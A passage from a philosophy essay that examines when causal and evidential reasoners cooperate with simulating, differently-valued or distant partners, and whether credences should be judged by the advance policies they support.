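People seem to respond to such information in a similar way. Oesterheld cites experiments by Shafir and Tversky in which 97 per cent of players defected when told that their partner had defected, and 84 per cent when told that their partner had cooperated. Only 63 per cent defected when told nothing. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, but evidential reasoning would also explain this.

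By contrast, a causal reasoner who might be the simulation in Newcomb's problem gains just as much from taking one box whatever it expects the other chooser to do. But if it learns that it is the real chooser, it stops cooperating and takes both boxes.

### A partner with different goals

Now suppose that whoever copied you also changed the copy's values. You want to create utopias, and your copy wants to make paperclips. Each of you controls a distant region of space and can use part of it for the other's goal, which sets back your own goal by *c* and advances the other's by *b*.

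You can tell which of the two agents you are just by noticing what you want. If you somehow were the paperclip-maker, you would not want to bring about utopias. The case therefore lacks both the doubt about who you are and the shared goal that the simulation argument depends on, so a causal reasoner makes no paperclips.

The simulation argument fails here because the paperclip-maker simulates nobody, not because its values differ from yours. If it decided what to do by simulating *you*, the simulation would want utopias and could cause some by cooperating.

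An evidential reasoner cooperates if the two choices are still correlated strongly enough. The matching acts look different, since you would make paperclips and your copy would build utopias, but it only matters whether you both decide for the same kind of reason.

Oesterheld thinks this is possible because the same way of making decisions can serve almost any values. But your acting for a particular reason is evidence only about agents who would act for that reason too. If you make paperclips because you have grown fond of them, you learn nothing about whether your copy will build utopias. You also can't gain by adopting the rule "everyone should cooperate except me", since a partner who reasons as you do would make the same exception for itself.

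DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, evidential reasoning gives the least support to cooperating with agents whose values differ from yours. You have the most to gain from cooperating with these agents, because those who share your goals will mostly do what you want anyway.

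### Civilisations that have never heard of you

Oesterheld mainly discusses cooperation in a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never interact. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, for a gain of 100 by the values of agents elsewhere. One of those agents may live in a fascinating world full of suffering that this agent could easily relieve. If the two think alike, each has evidential reason to help the other.

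The first agent knows her planet, her history and her values. She has no reason to think the other agent has simulated her, or even knows she exists. If she reasons causally, she continues to reduce suffering.

Evidential reasoners may cooperate even if most civilisations' choices are uncorrelated with their own. In Oesterheld's example, if an agent's cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of each of a billion others cooperating by one percentage point, it should expect ten million more of them to cooperate. He also considers agents whose choices are perfectly correlated and who can each gain *u* for their own values or give *v* to each of *k* others chosen at random. An agent that gives should expect to receive *kv* from the others, however many agents there are, so it should give whenever *kv* is more than *u*.

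This makes cooperation look better than it is, because it leaves out distant agents who share your values. If they cooperate too, they devote less to what you care about. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) includes this loss. In his model, you weight the gains by the probability that another agent has different values and the losses by the probability that it has yours. The number of agents multiplies both the gains and the losses, so when it is large, it doesn't affect whether the compromise is worthwhile.

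For example, suppose there are two goals, and the value of spending resources on either rises with the square root of the amount. If you think half of the other agents have each goal, the best compromise is for everyone to split their resources evenly. Both goals then do 41 per cent better than if all agents pursued only their own. But agents may take their own values as evidence that others share them. If agents with either goal think only a quarter of the others have the other goal, the best compromise is for each to give a tenth of their resources to the other goal, and the gain is about 5 per cent. If they think only a tenth of the others have the other goal, they should give about 1 per cent, and the gain is only 0.6 per cent.

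The gain shrinks so fast because there are fewer partners and each gives less. Treutlein finds that it shrinks more slowly if the value of resources rises logarithmically. He also suggests that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other agents are similar enough. So if DiGiovanni is right about correlation, the relevant share of agents with different values may be small, and even an evidential reasoner may have little to gain.

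The causal reasoner also refuses to cooperate in this model. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others' choices stay the same. If each agent's contribution to a goal simply adds to the total, the only Nash equilibrium is for all agents to pursue their own values. Treutlein therefore uses Spohn's *dependency equilibria*, in which each player judges its acts by what it expects the others to do given that act. He proves that any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. This shows that cooperation can be consistent with what evidential reasoners believe, but not that distant agents' choices are correlated. If the choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

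Committing in advance doesn't help a causal reasoner much either. If someone is going to copy you tomorrow, committing today to cooperate will cause your copies to cooperate, but it won't affect a civilisation that developed independently. Oesterheld mentions one exception, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches that contain near-copies of you. A commitment made now would affect the copies that split off later, so a causal reasoner could have reason to cooperate with them.

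Neal accepts a similar conclusion about large elections. Your decision to vote may be evidence that many like-minded people will vote, but he argues that this is no reason to vote. He concludes that you should stay at home under the assumptions philosophers usually make about the case, though he says these exclude most people's actual motives.

### Treating the partner as somewhere you might be

Cooper and colleagues' weighting method, described earlier, lets a causal reasoner cooperate in all three cases. It treats anything whose behaviour varies with your policy as a place where you might be choosing, whether or not it contains a simulation of you.

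In a symmetric dilemma with a perfectly correlated partner, you give credence 1/2 to choosing as yourself and 1/2 to choosing as the partner. If you are choosing as yourself, cooperating costs you *c*. If you are choosing as the partner, cooperating causes the partner to help you, which is worth *b*. The expected gain is

½*b* − ½*c*,

so you cooperate whenever *b* is more than *c*. For the twins with hats, the gain is $499,500.

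If the correlation is weaker, so that your cooperation raises the partner's chance of cooperating by *r*, you can keep the same credences but count only that increase. The gain is then ½*rb* − ½*c*, which is positive when *rb* > *c*. An evidential reasoner cooperates under the same condition.

The method can also work with the paperclip-maker as a partner. Cooper and colleagues allow the partner's acts to correspond to yours under different labels, so if you are choosing as the paperclip-maker, "cooperate" means "build utopias".

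But the method requires you to hold some very strange beliefs. Even though you can see that your hat is blue, you have to give credence 1/2 to choosing as the person in the red hat. If a billion distant civilisations each have the same weight as you, your credence in choosing as yourself is about one in a billion. You would have to be almost certain that you were choosing as an alien, even though you remember living on Earth.

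Unlike Dr. Evil, who had no evidence that could tell him whether he was the duplicate, you have enough evidence here to settle the question. The method requires ignoring it when you decide whether to cooperate.

You also have to keep your own goals while supposing that you are someone who doesn't share them. The paperclip-maker would lose *c* by building utopias and gain nothing. If you valued each outcome by the goals of whichever agent you might be, you would lose *c* by cooperating in either position, so you would refuse whatever your credences were. Cooper and colleagues avoid this because their framework contains only the agent's own preferences, so you imagine making the paperclip-maker's choice but judge the result by your own preference for utopias.

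In the original argument, by contrast, a simulation of you has your memories, and it can share your goals if you don't care only about yourself. The method keeps the form of that argument without the facts that made the doubt reasonable.

### Partners who sometimes simulate you

Some partners fall between these cases and the earlier ones. Suppose a partner simulates you with probability *s* and helps if the simulation cooperates. If it doesn't simulate you, it acts independently of your choice. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, and both the simulation and the real you want what is best for the real you.

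As before, a causal thirder's credence in being the simulation is *s*/(1 + *s*). The expected gain from cooperating is

(*sb* − *c*)/(1 + *s*),

so it cooperates when *sb* is more than *c*. The same calculation applies if you simply don't know whether the partner uses simulations, and *s* is your prior credence that it does.

A halfer gives credence only *s*/2 to being the simulation, so it cooperates when *s* is more than 2*c*/(*b* + *c*). When the benefit is much larger than the cost, this is nearly twice the thirder's threshold:

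| Benefit *b*, when *c* = 1 | Causal thirder cooperates if *s* is above | Causal halfer cooperates if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Cooper and colleagues point out that a weight of 1 or less in their method can be read as the probability that the partner runs a single simulation. But a weight can be read this way even if the partner runs no simulation. Suppose your twin is 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you do, mostly because you were brought up together, and you think there is a 5 per cent chance that your twin's choice depends on a simulation of you. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, an evidential reasoner counts the whole 40 points and cooperates, while a causal thirder counts only the 5 per cent and refuses.

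A weak correlation normally means that *s* is low. If the partner copies a simulation of you 5 per cent of the time, your cooperation should raise its chance of cooperating by at least five points, unless something else tends to make it do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld thinks few agents would be like that, since evolution is unlikely to favour them. So if your cooperating would make you only two points more confident that a stranger will cooperate, *s* should be no more than about 2 per cent.

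A strong correlation doesn't mean that *s* is high. Your human twin may nearly always choose as you do but be unable to simulate a brain. Your twin can at most imagine you, and whether you could be that imagined person depends on what counts as a model you might be. An implausible answer to that question can't matter if the benefit is only twice the cost, but it can if the benefit is a thousand times the cost, because a credence of just over 0.1 per cent is then enough for a thirder to cooperate.

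A partner that can run simulations can get help from causal reasoners by simulating them only some of the time. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the reasoners will always help if they expect the partner to simulate them slightly more than one time in ten. The partner then helps them only about a tenth of the time, so it gets nearly all the benefit of the trade and the reasoners do barely better than if they had refused.

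If your goals are impersonal, a distant civilisation that has never heard of Earth could still give you a causal reason to cooperate. It could simulate many kinds of civilisations, with invented planets and histories, and help the goals of those that cooperate. From the inside, one of these might seem just like yours, so you couldn't tell from your memories of Earth whether Earth was real.

Suppose there are a great many civilisations, and a fraction *q* of them each simulate *m* others, chosen so that the simulated civilisations are as varied as the real ones. Each of these simulators decides how much to help goals like yours by averaging what its simulations do, and its full help is worth *b* to you. There are then *qm* simulated civilisations for every real one. A simulation's choice changes its simulator's help by only 1/*m* of the full amount, so a causal thirder's expected gain from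 cooperating is

(*qm* × *b*/*m* − *c*)/(1 + *qm*) = (*qb* − *c*)/(1 + *qm*).

A civilisation cooperates when *qb* is more than *c*, where *q* is the share of civilisations that base their help on simulations. The number of civilisations doesn't matter, and neither does the number of simulations each one runs. So *q* takes the place of *s*, and with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, a civilisation cooperates only if *q* is more than a tenth.

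It is hard to say whether that many civilisations would run simulations. Simulating a civilisation takes a lot of computing power, and evidential reasoners may be able to cooperate without doing so. Oesterheld considers this an advantage of relying on correlation, since agents who know that they reason alike don't need to model each other in detail. But if most civilisations cooperate in that way, few will run the simulations that would give a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate too.

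## Whether beliefs should be judged by the policies they support

With thirding, a causal reasoner can stick to the best advance policy in a wide range of problems. With halfing, it often can't. It is tempting to conclude that thirding is the right rule of belief:

1. A rational agent follows the ex ante optimal policy.
2. A rational agent chooses as causal decision theory recommends, given the right beliefs.
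3. Therefore, the right beliefs are ones that allow a causal reasoner to follow the ex ante optimal policy.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. But if both premises hold in every problem, the right beliefs are sometimes very odd, as in the poisoned wine case.

Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that *justify* good policies. This is a demanding aim, because a belief you adopt only to reach a policy gives you no further reason to follow that policy.

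### Which policy counts as best

Cooper and colleagues judge policies by an evidential standard, which favours one-boxing even if the predictor read your DNA at birth. A causal standard favours two-boxing in that case, unless you imagine choosing before you were born and being able to set your own genes.

A causal theorist can therefore accept the first premise, read it causally, and take both boxes. She doesn't need to suppose that she might be a strand of DNA. If she reads the premise evidentially, she accepts that a correlation she can't influence is a reason to act, which causal theorists deny.

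Cooper and colleagues leave open how a prediction comes to depend on the agent's policy. They note that their standard matches the causal one if the agent judges from a time when it could still influence everything that will depend on its policy. If a predictor is going to scan and simulate you tomorrow, both standards favour one-boxing today. If it scanned you yesterday and you are sure you are the original, the causal standard applied today favours two-boxing, even if the simulation hasn't run yet.

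The best policy also depends on what you want to maximise. Suppose Beauty can stake a fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. Staking everything maximises her expected wealth but ruins her half the time. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* recommends staking a third, which maximises the growth rate of her wealth. The paper argues that her bets look equally good on Sunday and on waking, but this argument is about growth, so it won't persuade someone who wants the highest expected wealth.

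### Whether losses judged in advance matter

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining evidential reasoning with thirding, even though the combination fails the test. Briggs's bookmaker can take about $5 from a Beauty who reasons this way, using one bet on Sunday and another at each awakening. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bets, because she can see that the whole set loses money. If she can't commit, she wakes up thinking that tails is twice as likely as heads, and the bet she is offered looks good. She no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday, so he sees no reason for her to choose as if she did.

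If the coin-flipping predictor offers prizes that make one-boxing the better policy, a causal halfer who takes both boxes could say the same, because she isn't choosing in advance either.

One objection is that if Beauty would bind herself not to act on a credence, it is unclear in what sense she holds it. DiGiovanni answers that a decision theory ranks only available acts, and a commitment removes some of them. She still acts on the credence whenever she hasn't bound herself. Others hold as a basic principle that choices should be optimal from some earlier point of view. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this principle, but points out that the Dutch book argument then persuades only people who already accept it.

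In a later addendum, he cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between your present and future selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Separate people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without anyone being irrational. This fits the simulation argument well, since Neal insists that the simulation and the real chooser are two people. But these two want the same thing, so if they predictably fail to get it, it is reasonable to look for a mistake. The mistake could be in how they choose rather than in what they believe. In Conitzer's game with three awakenings, nobody disputes Beauty's credences, and a causal reasoner still does badly.

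A commenter on DiGiovanni's post compared his position to mixing purple paint. Two recipes add red at different steps, and someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. In the same way, the commenter argued, combining thirding with evidential reasoning counts Beauty's extra awakening twice, once in the probabilities and once in the payoffs. DiGiovanni replied that he isn't trying to make purple, which here stands for ex ante optimality, or following the policy that is best in advance. In his view, thirding is a claim about what the world is like and evidential decision theory is a claim about how to act, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. The comparison is a good warning for anyone who already wants the best advance policy, but it gives no reason to adopt that goal.

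Another commenter argued that agents will often have reason to change themselves so that their future selves stop updating in this way. Most later agents will then have stopped, so if updating is correct, almost nobody will reason correctly, which the commenter thought would be strange. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and no predecessor has bound him.

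### Reasons for belief that don't mention policies

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that asking which theory performs best can't settle what to believe or how to decide, because people disagree about what good performance is. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers compare what one-boxers and two-boxers receive, while two-boxers compare what the same person could receive from the same pair of boxes. A commenter on the paper replied that the idea of winning is still useful when a choice affects whether the situation arises, as it does with transparent boxes. That is a reason to consider whole policies, but a causal theorist can still ask which policies the agent can now influence.

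Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that don't appeal to performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Elga's principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence is one such principle. It gives you credence 1/2 in being a predictor's single simulation, and it doesn't depend on which boxes you should take. So the basic simulation argument doesn't rely on the inference from good policies to right beliefs. A causal theorist might want to use that inference to help choose between thirding and halfing, or to justify credence in being something that isn't a simulation.

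One can also argue for thirding without appealing to policies. DiGiovanni splits the probability that you would have your present evidence in a given world into the probability that you exist in that world and the share of its observers who have that evidence. If the probability that you exist is proportional to the number of observers, the product of the two factors is proportional to the number of observers with your evidence, which leads to thirding. If you were certain to exist in any suitable world, only the share matters. In that case, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 if her awakenings are the only observers, because they all have the same evidence.

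This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because it is hard to say how likely you were to exist. A commenter objected that DiGiovanni simply assumes you were equally likely to be any of the observers.

### Beliefs that depend on a theory of choice

If the second premise named evidential decision theory instead, the same argument would support halfing in Beauty's case. Two people could then agree about the coin, the drug and the awakenings but have to disagree about the probability of heads because they hold different views on causation and choice. Someone persuaded by a lecture against causal decision theory would have to raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. DiGiovanni calls this way of forming beliefs "bizarrely ad hoc".

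The test can also make the right beliefs depend on what you care about. In an example adapted from DiGiovanni, ten people sit in separate cubicles while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person picked at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays her $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails.

An evidential halfer in a red jacket has credence 1/2 in heads. If she cares only about her own money, she expects to gain 50 cents, so she accepts. But a policy of accepting loses her 40 cents on average when judged before the toss, because she is ten times as likely to get the offer on tails. If she instead cares about everyone's money and is sure that they will all choose alike, she expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $10 = −$4 and refuses, which is the best policy. By this test, halfing would be the right rule for a generous evidential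 reasoner but not for a selfish one.

A causal thirder has credence 10/11 in tails and refuses, whether she is selfish or generous. This is a point in favour of thirding for causal reasoners, but anyone who is unsure about causal decision theory can't use it to settle what to believe about the coin.

Some people accept that beliefs depend on decision theory in this way. DiGiovanni quotes Paul Christiano's example of a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time and reports that a mathematical statement is true. If the statement seemed as likely as not beforehand, Christiano thinks you should clearly bet on it as if it were 99 per cent probable. On this view, as DiGiovanni describes it, there is no particular reason to have beliefs except to set such odds. A credence of 1/3 or 1/2 in heads is then just part of a method for choosing bets, and different methods can use different numbers.

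DiGiovanni asks whether you would give up beliefs altogether if you had only one decision to make in your life and nobody could offer you a Dutch book. You would presumably still expect some things more than others.

### Giving up causal decision theory instead

Others keep the first premise and reject the second. They think causal reasoning goes wrong in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the twins believe about who they are. Suppose two identical programs with identical inputs each care only about their own money, and one is 99 per cent confident that the other will keep $1,000 rather than send $1,000,000. According to causal decision theory, sending the $1,000,000 is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to that program. But if it sends the money, its twin certainly does too, so it receives $1,000,000. Critics object to choosing on the basis of an amount that the program knows it won't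 get. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 is the value of sending the money with the twin's choice held fixed, for comparison with the $11,000 from keeping it, and not a forecast.

Some of these critics add that they take one box in Newcomb's problem because they would end up with a million dollars instead of a thousand, not because they might be simulated.

What persuades people is weak evidence about which argument is sound, but it matters here because the ex ante standard appeals to people for much the same reason. If you think the best policy is rational because of what its followers receive, you can follow it without adjusting your beliefs to make a causal calculation give the same answer. Faced with two transparent boxes, for example, you could leave the $1,000 behind while being sure that both are real. DiGiovanni quotes a similar complaint about the advice to "believe whatever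 you have to in order to do the right thing".

Causal theorists can reply that following the best policy directly has its own problems. You still have to decide from what point of view a policy is best, and if you judge policies evidentially, you may have to let a correlation with your genes influence your choice.

### Whether the weights are beliefs

Cooper and colleagues' weighting method relies most heavily on the inference that beliefs are right if they support good policies, because the method can give you credence in being something that nobody has simulated. The best policy doesn't determine these credences, which is one reason to doubt that they are beliefs.

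Suppose a predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. It might be the coin-flipping predictor, or it might always simulate you once but, a quarter of the time, do the opposite of what the simulation indicates. As before, the transparent box holds *T* and the opaque box can hold *M*.

| How the predictor works | Thirder's credence in being the simulation | How much one-boxing raises the chance of a full box, if you are the simulation | Expected gain from one-boxing |
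|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates you half the time | 1/3 | 100 points | *M*/3 − 2*T*/3 |
| Always simulates you, then reverses the result a quarter of the time | 1/2 | 50 points | *M*/4 − *T*/2 |

The gain is positive in both cases when *M* is more than 2*T*, which is also when one-boxing is the best policy. Whether your credence should be 1/3 or 1/2 depends on what the predictor does. If it doesn't simulate you, either credence leads to the right choice, and no fact about simulations determines which is correct.

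The weights may therefore only be a way to calculate a slope. You have to know how the prediction varies with your policy before you can find them, and you can then work out the best policy without them. Clifton and DiGiovanni make a similar point about arguments that rational agents act as if they had some set of prior probabilities. The probabilities that fit your decisions "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse".

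The weights can also change with your policy. This alone doesn't disqualify them, since the absentminded driver's credence in being at the first exit depends on his policy too. But his credence changes because his policy affects how often he reaches the second exit. Suppose you always use the smallest weights that the method allows. With the 75 per cent predictor, your credence in choosing as the predictor is 2/5 if you always take one box and 1/3 if you toss a coin, although there is one prediction in either case.

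DiGiovanni suggests checking beliefs against what you expect on reflection. If you think you may be a simulation, you expect that your experience may stop once you have chosen. By contrast, the twin in the blue hat gives credence 1/2 to choosing as the twin in the red hat, but doesn't expect to see a red hat in the mirror.

The best defence of the weights is that they are less arbitrary than this makes them sound. Cooper and colleagues don't let them depend on how much the outcomes are worth, so the same credences have to work for all prizes. Without that rule, you could be certain of being the simulation whenever one-boxing was the better policy and certain of being real whenever it wasn't. If the predictor simulates you half the time and then does exactly what the simulation indicates, only a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation meets this requirement. At 1/4, you would sometimes take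 both boxes when you should take one, and at 1/2, you would sometimes take one when you should take both.

The weights also agree with ordinary thirding when there are real simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that if a dependant runs *N* simulations of you, a weight of *N* gives you exactly the beliefs a thirder would have.

But the method also allows other weights, as it did for Theodora. If a predictor runs one perfect simulation of you and you give the simulation twice your own weight, your credence in being it is 2/3, although thirders and halfers agree that it should be 1/2.

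The weights therefore match a thirder's beliefs only if you set them by counting the simulations. That count justifies the belief regardless of which policy is best. When nobody simulates you, there is nothing to count, and the main reason to give a dependant any weight is that this supports the policy you wanted to justify.
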